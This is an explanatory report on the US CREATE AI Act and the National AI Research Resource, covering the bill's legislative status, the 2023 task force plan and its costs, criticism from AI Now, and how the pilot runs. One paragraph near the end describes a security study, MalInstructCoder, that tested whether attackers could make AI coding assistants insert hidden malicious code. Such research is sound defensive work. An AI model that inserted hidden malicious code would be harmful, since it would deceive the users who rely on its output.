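# The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

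## What the CREATE AI Act is and where it stands

The CREATE AI Act is a bill in the US Congress that would write the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. The first part of its name stands for "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment". NAIRR is a shared program, so far only a pilot, that gives researchers, teachers and students computing power, data and AI models that many of them could not otherwise afford. The bill is led in the House (H.R. 2385) by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia), and in the Senate (S. 4441) by Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico). The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026.

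The full House had not voted on the CREATE AI Act by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven AI bills that had come out of committee and none that had reached the House floor. A day later, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House had left early and would not return until after the November midterm elections. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

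The act has sponsors from both parties. The tracking service LegiScan lists 35 sponsors of the House bill, 26 Democrats and nine Republicans (*CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). The Senate bill has three from each party, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

### Why AI research needs compute, data and models

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication, so the usual chips for it are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. People in the field call the processing power this takes "compute" and usually measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for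 one hour.

Training a model on 1,000 GPUs for thirty days, a small run by the standards of the leading companies, takes 720,000 GPU-hours. A university group with eight GPUs of its own would need a little over ten years to do the same. For research, one run is seldom enough. To find out whether a change in the training data makes a model more truthful, for example, a careful group trains it with and without the change, then repeats both from several random starting points, because a single pair of runs can differ by luck. Fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a new task) and testing a finished model on tens of thousands of questions also take GPU time.

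Academic researchers also lack data. Companies gather it from their users, buy licenses from publishers and pay people to clean and label the results. Much of the data academics want is held by institutions that have good reasons not to share it. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) describes a hospital whose records could help researchers study a rare condition but which keeps them inside its own systems, and a university that has the team to lead such a study but not the computing power. The difficulty is real, though Klosowski founded an AI infrastructure venture and so has an interest in shared computing.

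Companies own the most capable AI models, and outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish, which is less than it used to be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes the most capable systems as the least transparent and reports that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The United Nations University includes releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in that trend. This leaves scientists with little information for studying how these systems came to behave as they do.

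Stanford HAI puts industry's share of notable AI models at over 90%. It also estimates that the computing power behind these models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows about 36-fold in three years, roughly the length of an ordinary federal research grant. A cluster that looked respectable at the start of a grant may therefore look very small by the end.

The 90% figure covers only standout models, not AI research as a whole, and Stanford HAI found that AI publications kept growing. The figure also doesn't explain why industry is so far ahead. Companies pay better than universities and have products to sell, and extra GPU-hours would change neither of these.

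The bill's supporters mainly cite the cost of AI research. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), Sen. Todd Young's announcement of the Senate bill, quotes Sen. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat and cosponsor, as saying that this expense has pushed too many American researchers "to the sidelines". In the same announcement, Daniel Colson, who directs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, gives a different reason, that scientists outside AI companies should be able to test the companies' models rigorously for themselves. Such testing requires compute, but most of all it requires access to the models.

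### NSF, NAIRR and what a researcher actually gets

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities, apart from medicine, which has its own funder. Congress created it in 1950. NSF does very little research itself. Scientists submit proposals, panels of other scientists judge them, and NSF makes grants to those it selects. Since the 1980s it has also paid universities and other institutions to run supercomputers that researchers elsewhere in the country can apply to use.

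NAIRR applies that arrangement to AI. ASME, a society of mechanical engineers, reports in *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* that NSF launched the pilot in 2024 after an executive order from President Biden, and that the pilot kept running even after President Trump revoked the order. A NAIRR set up by law would provide more than chips, including access to AI models, curated datasets, technical training and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems), according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Much of the pilot's supply comes from organizations other than NSF. Legis1, summarizing advocates' case for the program, counts 13 federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners. Two researchers with NAIRR support may therefore receive quite different resources.

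A cloud credit pays for computing at a single cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, up to a fixed sum in dollars. These companies rent out the computers in their data centers over the internet, by the hour or the minute. The researcher can often start the same day, pick the type of chip and install whatever software the project needs. But storage also uses up the credit, as does moving data out in many cases, and how much computing the credit buys depends on the company's prices. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, a $10,000 credit buys 5,000 GPU-hours. That is under 1% of the training run described above, though it's plenty for many smaller experiments.

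Researchers receive supercomputer time as an allowance of hours and are not billed for it. The machine is at a university or a national laboratory, and very fast connections between its chips let thousands of them work on one problem together. To run a job, a researcher submits a short script to a queue, stating how many chips the job needs and for how long. Scheduling software starts the job once enough chips are free, which may take minutes or days. Researchers must follow the operators' rules on software and on how long a job may run.

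With access to a company's model, the researcher needs almost no hardware. A program on an ordinary laptop sends a question to the company's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The company measures usage in tokens, which are fragments of words. A researcher can find out this way how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but usually not why, because the weights stay with the company. The company can also change or retire the model halfway through the study. A researcher who wants to study how a model works internally needs one whose weights are free to download, and GPUs to run it on.

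The unit matters in any total reported for NAIRR. A million dollars in cloud credits, a million GPU-hours and a million free queries are very different amounts of help, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them.

### How a bill becomes law

The House and the Senate must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. Sponsors often introduce similar versions of a bill in both chambers, called companion bills, so that two committees can work in parallel. H.R. 2385, from March 2025, and S. 4441, from April 2026, are companion bills. Companion bills need not match word for word, and committee amendments can add further differences. If the chambers pass different texts, either one accepts the other's version or the two negotiate a common one.

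Each bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject, which for the CREATE AI Act is the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in the House and the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate. The committee may hold hearings. If it wants to go ahead, it meets for a "markup", where members propose amendments and vote. One common kind of amendment, an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", replaces the bill's entire text. Obernolte offered one for H.R. 2385 at the June markup, and the House committee adopted it by voice vote. A final vote to "report" the bill sends it to the full chamber.

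A bill reported by committee is not guaranteed a floor vote. The majority party's leaders decide whether to bring it up, and many bills are still waiting when the Congress ends. The House Science Committee reported ten AI bills at that markup, so H.R. 2385 was waiting alongside several others.

House leaders have two main ways to bring a bill to the floor. On the ordinary route, the Rules Committee first sets the terms of debate, including which amendments members may offer, and the bill then needs a simple majority. Bills that few members oppose can take a faster route called "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments from the floor but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting.

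The House routinely reaches the two-thirds majority needed to pass a bill under suspension of the rules, frequently without counting votes. The Congressional Record has a typical case in H.R. 390, a bill on using NASA technology against wildfires. Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, moved to suspend the rules and pass it, and the bill passed when the presiding member put the question and judged that two-thirds were in favor. An AI bill, H.R. 3679, passed the same way on February 23, 2026, with Babin's motion, the debate and a voice vote all on one day, according to CongressDocket. When members insist on a recorded vote, the margin is often huge. The House passed S. 254 under suspension in June 2026 by 404–14, according to Legilist, when 279 votes would have been enough.

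The day after the House passed H.R. 3679, the bill arrived in the Senate and went to the Commerce Committee, which also has S. 4441. The Senate has no equivalent of the House's fast track, but it passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which is even quicker. A single senator can block that by objecting. The leaders then generally need 60 votes to end debate, and they have to use floor time that could go to other bills. If both chambers pass the same text, the bill goes to the president to sign or veto.

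### Authorization and appropriation

Congress usually sets up programs and funds them in separate laws. An authorization creates a program or permits spending on it, often with a dollar figure for each year. An appropriation, which Congress normally passes annually, provides the money an agency may spend. Different committees write the two, and the appropriators can provide less than the authorized amount, or nothing.

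At the June markup, for example, Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment to a different bill that would have raised the authorization for a proposed AI security center to $100 million. Had it become law, the center could have received up to that amount, but only after Congress appropriated the money. Some bills give an agency a task and no money. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes a Senate bill, S. 4407, that would have NSF study how AI chatbots affect children and teenagers, and lists its funding as "No direct appropriations". NSF would have to pay for the study from its existing budget.

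The CREATE AI Act is an authorization bill. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, written for a group that endorsed the bill, says it would "permanently establish" NAIRR. That is accurate about the program's legal standing. NSF runs the pilot under its general powers and could wind it down, but once a law requires the program, permanently ending it would take another law. Congress would still decide its funding each year along with the rest of NSF's budget. The advocates whose case Legis1 summarizes ask for both "statutory authorization and sustained funding", and they are right to list them separately. NSF has been paying for the pilot since 2024 without any law that establishes NAIRR.

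### When this Congress ends

The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters then have to introduce a new bill and take it through committee again, even if the old one had already cleared committee. An earlier version of the CREATE AI Act lapsed this way after the House Science Committee advanced it in September 2024 (Axios, 2024). Obernolte and Beyer introduced the current version, H.R. 2385, in March 2025.

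The 119th Congress has only the short session after the election left, and the CREATE AI Act is competing for attention with other AI business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter controls on AI chip exports to the year-end defense bill.

Democrats will take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Lau and colleagues put the margins at no less than 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. The majority party picks the committee chairs, so both relevant committees will have new ones. That won't necessarily hurt the bill, because most of its House sponsors are Democrats and Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, is one of the six senators sponsoring S. 4441. But a new version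 would still have to start with introduction and referral to committee.

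## The 2023 task force plan and the bill that lapsed in 2025

### From a research cloud to a task force

The idea behind NAIRR goes back to 2019, when Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, the co-directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), proposed a national research cloud, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). They made their case at more length in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), citing a Google chatbot that had taken nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train. They wanted researchers to have affordable computing and secure access to government data, such as Medicare records. The leaders of 22 universities had signed a joint letter in support, but Stanford HAI held it back when the pandemic began. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how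 a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li suggested spending $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, also took up the idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2020 the commission recommended working with companies, partly to avoid the start-up costs of a government data center. Its final report called for NAIRR by name, according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office.

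In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, Congress told NSF to set up a task force on NAIRR but did not create the resource itself. The task force had to determine whether such a resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a plan for building it. The law listed nine subjects for the plan, including governance, security, civil liberties and long-term funding.

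The task force started work in June 2021 with twelve members, four each from universities, government and private organizations. The interim report by the NAIRR Task Force (2022) lists Li and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, among them. The final report came out on January 24, 2023, after eleven public meetings and two rounds of public comment.

### Who would govern NAIRR and who would run it

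In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force concluded that NAIRR was feasible and advisable. It based NAIRR's structure on how the United States runs synchrotrons and high-field magnets for scientists. One agency manages the core of such a facility, and other agencies pay for the experimental stations their own researchers need.

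A majority of the task force chose NSF as the core agency for NAIRR. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies, chaired by the head of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, would set NAIRR's direction. The task force dropped the separate governing board proposed in its interim report because two bodies at the top might give conflicting instructions.

An office of eight to ten federal employees inside NSF would run a competition to choose the operating entity and then supervise it. The operating entity, a non-government organization or a consortium, would build the website for reaching NAIRR, allocate computing time, write the rules and help users. Universities, national laboratories and companies would supply computing, data and training as "resource providers", so the operating entity would not own most of the computers. Four boards of six to eight people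 each would advise on science, technology, ethics and users' needs, and an outside evaluator would check the results every year.

Under the task force's plan, Congress would fund the operating entity and the evaluation through NSF, but it would give the money for computing and data, about 85% of the total, to various agencies. The task force reasonably feared that a single agency would neglect researchers in fields outside its own mission. But each agency would then have to request and win its share, and if one failed, NAIRR would have less to offer, however well NSF did its part.

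### What it would offer, and to whom

The computing would come from university and government machines and rented commercial cloud. The task force wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. It set the opening capacity at 48 to 60 million hours on four-GPU servers, or 192 to 240 million GPU-hours.

The task force gave two examples of how researchers could divide this capacity. In one, 50,000 researchers and students each get 1,000 server-hours, or 4,000 GPU-hours. In the other, 25,000 people get that allowance, and up to 40 teams a year can each tackle a problem as large as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That leaves each team roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours, more than three times the thirty-day training run described earlier. Capacity would later triple.

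These numbers were large for academic research but still left universities behind the leading companies. GPT-3 was already more than two years old when the report came out, and the task force noted that Google had built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021.

Users would also get training materials, access to testbeds, a searchable catalog of datasets, and a shared library where researchers could post and document their own data and code. To use confidential federal statistics, researchers would apply through the government's existing process rather than a separate one run by NAIRR.

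The main users would be researchers, teachers and students based in the United States, at universities, nonprofits, government agencies and federally funded research centers. Startups and small businesses would qualify if they held certain federal research grants. Stanford HAI (2022) had warned that letting in companies with federal grants at launch could cause regulatory and logistical delays, but the task force included them. Other private researchers could get limited access for work in the public interest.

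How a person applied would depend on how much computing they wanted. A teacher who needed about $1,000 worth for a class would fill in a simple form and hear back within two weeks. A large research project would need a full proposal, which expert panels would judge every quarter. Agencies could also attach NAIRR credits to the research grants they already make. The operating entity's leaders would hold back 5–10% of the resources for urgent work like that in the early months of COVID-19. Users who ran out of free computing time might be able to buy more.

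### Safeguards on privacy, civil rights and security

The task force split NAIRR into two zones. NAIRR-Open would hold public data and have a simple login, so that a class could use it easily. NAIRR-Secure would consist of closed computing environments for legally protected data, such as health records.

The task force's plan for system security combined federal guidelines with a scheme called the Five Safes. Suppose a researcher wants to study restricted patient records. Reviewers approve the project (safe projects). The researcher completes training and signs a security agreement (safe people), then works inside a monitored system (safe settings) on records that staff have altered so that people are hard to identify (safe data). Before any results leave the system, staff check that the results don't reveal private information (safe outputs). The task force expected NAIRR to open with public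 data only, because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer.

On civil rights, the operating entity would work with the Ethics Advisory Board on criteria for judging datasets and research proposals. Staff would quarantine datasets with legal, ethical or discrimination problems, and keep an archive of retired datasets so that researchers could study their biases. Every user would take annual training, and a public register would list each project's team, data and methods. The draft bill attached to the task force's report would also require NAIRR to have a process for auditing research for privacy, civil rights and safety.

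The ethics board could only advise. Officials on the Steering Committee would review the criteria, and the operating entity would apply them. The plan also left out much of the detail. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of National AI Research Resource*, Russell Wald, who welcomed much of the plan, asked how NAIRR would guarantee individuals' privacy when agencies contributed administrative data, and how anyone would review what researchers produced from it. The task force had left most of these questions to an operating entity that did not yet exist.

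### What it would cost and how long it would take

The task force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years.

| | Resource providers | Operating entity | Outside evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| Each of years 2–6 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six years | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | $2.65 billion |

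The operating entity's usual $60 million would include $15 million each for training and user support, for technology development, and for governance and other expenses. Another $10 million would go to the website and linking the providers, and $5 million to data curation. The draft bill authorized $440 million a year for six years, $10 million less than the plan's figure for the first year.

The task force based its estimate on what one agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Researchers had requested more computing time than was available, so the task force scaled that spending up to the level that would have met demand. The result was just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per 1,000 users. It then allowed for growth in the field and added the cost of data, software and training.

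At the old ratio, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 users. The task force wanted enough capacity for 150,000 people at 1,000 server-hours each, so the plan would work only if computing got much cheaper or most people used less of it than in the past. Cheaper computing was reasonable to expect, since newer chips do more work per dollar. Still, the $2.6 billion is best read as a rough estimate of the program's size. At $440 million a year, it was also less than half the low end of the range Li suggested early on.

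Construction would go in four phases:

1. In the first year, Congress provides the money, NSF sets up its office, and the government chooses the operating entity.
2. The operating entity hires staff, writes its policies within six months, and signs up the first resource providers.
3. NAIRR opens to researchers within nine months of the operating entity's award, and no later than 21 months after the program's launch.
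4. By the fourth year NAIRR reaches steady operation, with at least 18 resource providers.

Computing hardware ages quickly, so the task force planned a new round of awards every two years. Each award would last six years, so about a third of NAIRR would be replaced in each round. The budget stayed flat at $750 million per round. If the computing behind leading AI models keeps growing 3.3 times a year, the rate cited earlier, it will grow about elevenfold between rounds, and cheaper chips alone are unlikely to make up the difference.

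The task force also offered a quicker option, in which NSF could start a small pilot on existing machines while the permanent program was being built. The pilot is the part of the plan that went ahead, after an executive order in 2023.

### The objection about the cloud companies

The sharpest criticism came in October 2021, before the plan existed. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study technology's effects on society, sent the task force a joint comment urging it to recommend against shared computing. They argued that a few companies owned the only infrastructure large enough for such research, along with the software tools researchers use on it, so NAIRR would have to rent from them. They said this would send public money to the firms whose dominance had created the problem, make researchers even more dependent on their products, and make the firms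 harder for the government to regulate.

The two groups had some good evidence about what NAIRR's supporters wanted. They pointed out that the national security commission included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and they quoted Etchemendy telling the magazine *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be outdated within a few years. Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

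They suggested other uses for the money. NSF could expand its existing AI research institutes and stop letting companies co-fund them. It could pay for scholarships and for research in law, history and the social sciences, which needs little computing. The government could also fund audits of companies' AI systems.

Google and IBM replied that no company would have a monopoly if NAIRR used several cloud providers, as FedScoop reported in *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. That addresses the risk of depending on one company but does little to address the critics' main complaint, which was about the large companies as a group.

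The NAIRR Task Force listed the two groups' comment in an appendix to its final report, among the 84 it received in that round, but did not discuss their argument in the text. Its reply can only be inferred from the design. NAIRR would include university and government machines as well as commercial cloud. Providers would compete for awards, no award could exceed $200 million, and each round would have at least six winners. The plan also met Etchemendy's worry about obsolescence by replacing hardware regularly, while still using public machines.

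But the task force put no limit on the share of the money that could go to cloud companies. It left the split to the outcome of each competition, and it told the operating entity to negotiate discounted contracts with commercial clouds from the start. Under those rules, the companies might have received a small part of the $2.25 billion or most of it.

The critics went too far in claiming that there was no short- or medium-term alternative to the companies' platforms, since universities were already running large supercomputers with NSF money. But they had found a real gap in how the plan dealt with the split between public and commercial computing, and the cost figures give them some support. Wald, who would have liked more detail from the task force on the split, told Stanford HAI that for machines in continuous use, federal computing had worked out seven times cheaper than subsidizing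 commercial cloud credits. Cloud credits make more sense for short or irregular jobs, where a dedicated machine would sit idle. If stretching public money had been the top priority, the plan would have explicitly assigned steady work to public machines.

In April 2024, after the pilot had begun, AI Now's Sarah Myers West was still skeptical of NAIRR's goals in an interview for Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

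### The first CREATE AI Act

Members of Congress introduced the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023, six months after the task force's final report. Its Senate sponsors included Heinrich, Young, Booker and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, all of whom also sponsor the current Senate bill. MeriTalk reports that NSF would oversee NAIRR through a program management office, much as the task force had proposed.

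The House version, H.R. 5077, drew 68 cosponsors, 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM as endorsers. Google and IBM both sell cloud computing, so these endorsements would not have reassured the critics of 2021. But they are weak evidence for the critics' argument, since companies also gain from a larger supply of trained researchers.

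The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024. The House Science Committee followed on September 11, when it advanced nine AI bills. Axios that day described the CREATE AI Act as ready for floor action in both chambers. Neither chamber passed it, and BillTrack50 marks the House bill as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

The reason the bill failed is not documented. MeriTalk reports that it did not advance past the Senate Commerce Committee but does not say why, and the bill trackers list only dates. The bill may simply have run out of time, since the House committee voted on it less than four months before the Congress ended, with a presidential election in between.

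Cost may also explain why the bill lapsed, but the evidence is thin. The Congressional Budget Office does not appear to have published a cost estimate for H.R. 5077, so the task force's $2.6 billion was the main figure in circulation. Congress showed little sign of providing money on that scale. Heinrich's office says he included $30 million for NAIRR in a spending bill for fiscal year 2025, about 7% of what the task force wanted per year.

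The House sponsors reintroduced their bill in March 2025 with no funding level and relied on contributions from partners. Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) attributed both choices to the federal budget climate and the cuts expected at research agencies. The sponsors were clearly concerned about funding by then, whether or not it had stopped the first bill.

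## The pilot program since January 2024

### How the pilot began and outlasted its schedule

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety that also gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of NAIRR. NSF met the deadline, opening the pilot on January 24, 2024, exactly a year after the task force's final report. The pilot started with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*.

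The pilot had no budget line of its own. Katie Antypas, who directs the NSF office that pays for research computing, noted in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (2024) that Congress had not yet appropriated any money for NAIRR. NSF assembled the pilot from supercomputers it was already funding, resources from other agencies, and donations. The pilot's steering committee and program office resembled those in the task force's plan.

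The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed NAIRR, and NSF says the plan emphasizes sustained operations and broader access for researchers.

NSF had planned a two-year trial, and in May 2025 its *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) still gave January 2026 as the pilot's completion date. NSF instead kept taking applications while it looked for an organization to run NAIRR for the longer term, and announced its choice in September 2026. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, though no law yet requires it.

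The pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* asked for projects on testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them against attack, and said that other subjects might be considered "secondarily". By September 2025 the pilot had six focus areas. One combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the others included automation, simulation, open-source tools and training students. Safety researchers can still apply, but their work no longer has the priority it had in 2024.

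### What agencies and companies contribute

Few of NSF's federal partners supply much computing. The main exception is the Department of Energy, which pledged time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on test machines with unusual AI chips. The department and the National Institutes of Health, which also offers biomedical data, lead the part of the pilot that deals with sensitive data. NASA, the Department of Agriculture, the Geological Survey and the Patent and Trademark Office provide datasets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing and risk management.

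The companies and nonprofits made pledges in very different units. These are some of the main ones:

| Partner | Pledge |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits on its Azure cloud, plus access to leading models |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in tools and staff time for linking records while protecting privacy |
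| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 for minority-serving institutions |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for ten researchers on climate-related projects |
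| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours toward a large general-purpose model for science |

These are promises, but Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that 80% of partner resources were in use. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had support from agencies and 172 had support from industry, with some counted in both groups. A single project can draw on several donors. For example, a University of Michigan team looking for energy-storage materials used NVIDIA's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

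Donors can also stop giving. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants from January 2026, lists the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The companies may have delivered what they promised, but applicants that month could not request NVIDIA's cloud, which had been the largest pledge with a dollar value.

The pilot lost its biggest public machine, Summit, even earlier. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that Summit made up 87.5% of the computing capacity in the original set of machines, and it was due to shut down that October. Newer systems have since joined. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 GPUs in the class of the H100, an NVIDIA AI chip released in 2022, across five university machines, along with many older chips. CSET had estimated that the original set was equivalent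 to about 5,000 H100s, so the public machines probably had less raw capacity in early 2026 than at the launch. However, pilot projects could only ever use a fraction of Summit's time.

### How a researcher applies

Applicants must work in the United States, and the eligible institutions are much the same as in the task force's plan. Non-US citizens can use most of the machines, and graduate students can apply with a letter from their adviser, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by Granted, which sells grant-finding software. Projects must involve AI, and their results must be open. NSF publishes each project's title, abstract and lead researcher.

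The pilot doesn't pay for the research itself, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should already have funding for it. This matters most to the people the program is most meant to reach, because free GPU-hours are of little use to a professor who cannot pay a student to use them.

A researcher first picks one of four options. A research project runs for up to 12 months and suits most scientific work. A classroom project provides computing for a course. A start-up project lasts up to three months on a single resource, and the researcher gets an answer within two weeks. A "deep partnership" pairs a team with a company or computing center that wants to work closely with it.

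For a research project, the applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages covering the scientific goal, the computing required, any technical help the team wants and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess whether the project fits the focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the project needs NAIRR. There is no upper limit on the request, but the applicant must justify the amount.

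Many proposals fail on that last point. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a training session for applicants, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) go through sample requests. In a weak one, the applicants ask for 18,000 hours on four-GPU servers (72,000 GPU-hours), but the earlier experiments they cite took roughly 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours each, and they don't explain how they got from those figures to their request. In a sample rated excellent, the applicants plan 200 training runs and cite their own earlier work, in which one run took about 500 GPU-hours. They split the runs between two machines, asking for 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on specialized chips on the other.

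Another excellent sample requests $16,000 worth of OpenAI tokens, and no hardware, to run a public data service for a year. The request is based on a monthly cost of $1,335, which is a small arithmetic error, since the cost should be $1,375 at the prices quoted.

After review, a matching committee decides which machine or service each successful project gets, and it may give a project less than it requested. Every provider has a representative on this committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. A researcher who wants to use OpenAI's credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models cannot do this, which is awkward for a program meant to support independent testing.

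Under the official timetable, proposals submitted by the 15th of a month receive a decision by the end of the next month. Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for a decision, then one to three weeks to set up access. The research team submits progress reports during the project and a final report at the end.

OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that makes software for privacy-preserving research, reports in *Two Years In* that during its first year in the pilot it saw review delays and rejections "without clear recourse", and had little chance to talk to applicants before decisions came out. It credits the start-up and deep partnership options with significant improvements in the second year.

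### How many projects, and whose

The reported number of research teams or projects in the pilot has doubled in a year. NSF reported over 400 research teams in September 2025. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported over 600 teams, plus 6,000 students, across all 50 states by spring 2026. NVIDIA reported over 700 projects in June, but a July 1 op-ed in *Fortune* urging Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act still used the figure of over 600. In September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900 for the same period, but that number includes educators as well as research teams.

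Each total counts a team with a few thousand dollars in model credits the same as a team with months on a supercomputer.

Demand has far exceeded supply, though it is hard to say by how much. The first call drew more than 150 requests. DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first awards in May 2024, 27 of them for time on NSF-funded machines. By April 2025, Antypas was reporting over 600 requests and 350 approved projects, about 1.7 requests per approval.

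The gap looks far wider in GPU-hours. According to OpenMined's *One Year In*, researchers had requested nearly 100 million by the first annual meeting, in February 2025. NSF does not appear to have published a comparable total for hours granted. The five university machines with H100-class chips would supply 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, about an eighth of the amount requested, if they ran around the clock solely on NAIRR work. In practice they have many other users, though older machines and company donations add to the supply.

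Requests are a poor measure of need when the computing is free and has no cap, though OpenMined calls the 100 million figure evidence of "massive unmet need". The average request was for around 165,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the 50,000 in the excellent sample, and a few very large proposals may account for much of the total. There is clearly a shortage, though its size is unknown. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* also reports that scarce GPUs limit both experienced users and newcomers.

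Most applications came from large research universities. OpenMined reports that 69% of requests came from R1 universities, the top tier in the standard classification of American research institutions, 22% from other universities and colleges, and 5% from nonprofits. Fewer than 200 of the country's several thousand colleges are R1. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since R1 universities employ most AI researchers. But the pilot's main justification is that it reaches researchers who have no other access to AI resources, and a year later OpenMined still described under-resourced institutions as "only a fraction" of users.

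Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, told Government Technology that newcomers often don't know which resource to try first. A professor at a university with its own supercomputing center can ask the staff there.

### What some of the projects found

Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot to study the security of AI coding assistants, which write software from a user's instructions. They built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make an assistant insert hidden malicious code into output that still looked normal. NSF reports that the team found a new cybersecurity risk, in which attackers target the AI system instead of the software it produces.

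A Cornell University team had a start-up allocation for KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment that tests how well AI systems understand physical objects. A model looks at images of a rope and has to untie it, tie it or turn one knot into another. The researchers trained and tested several AI methods, which did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

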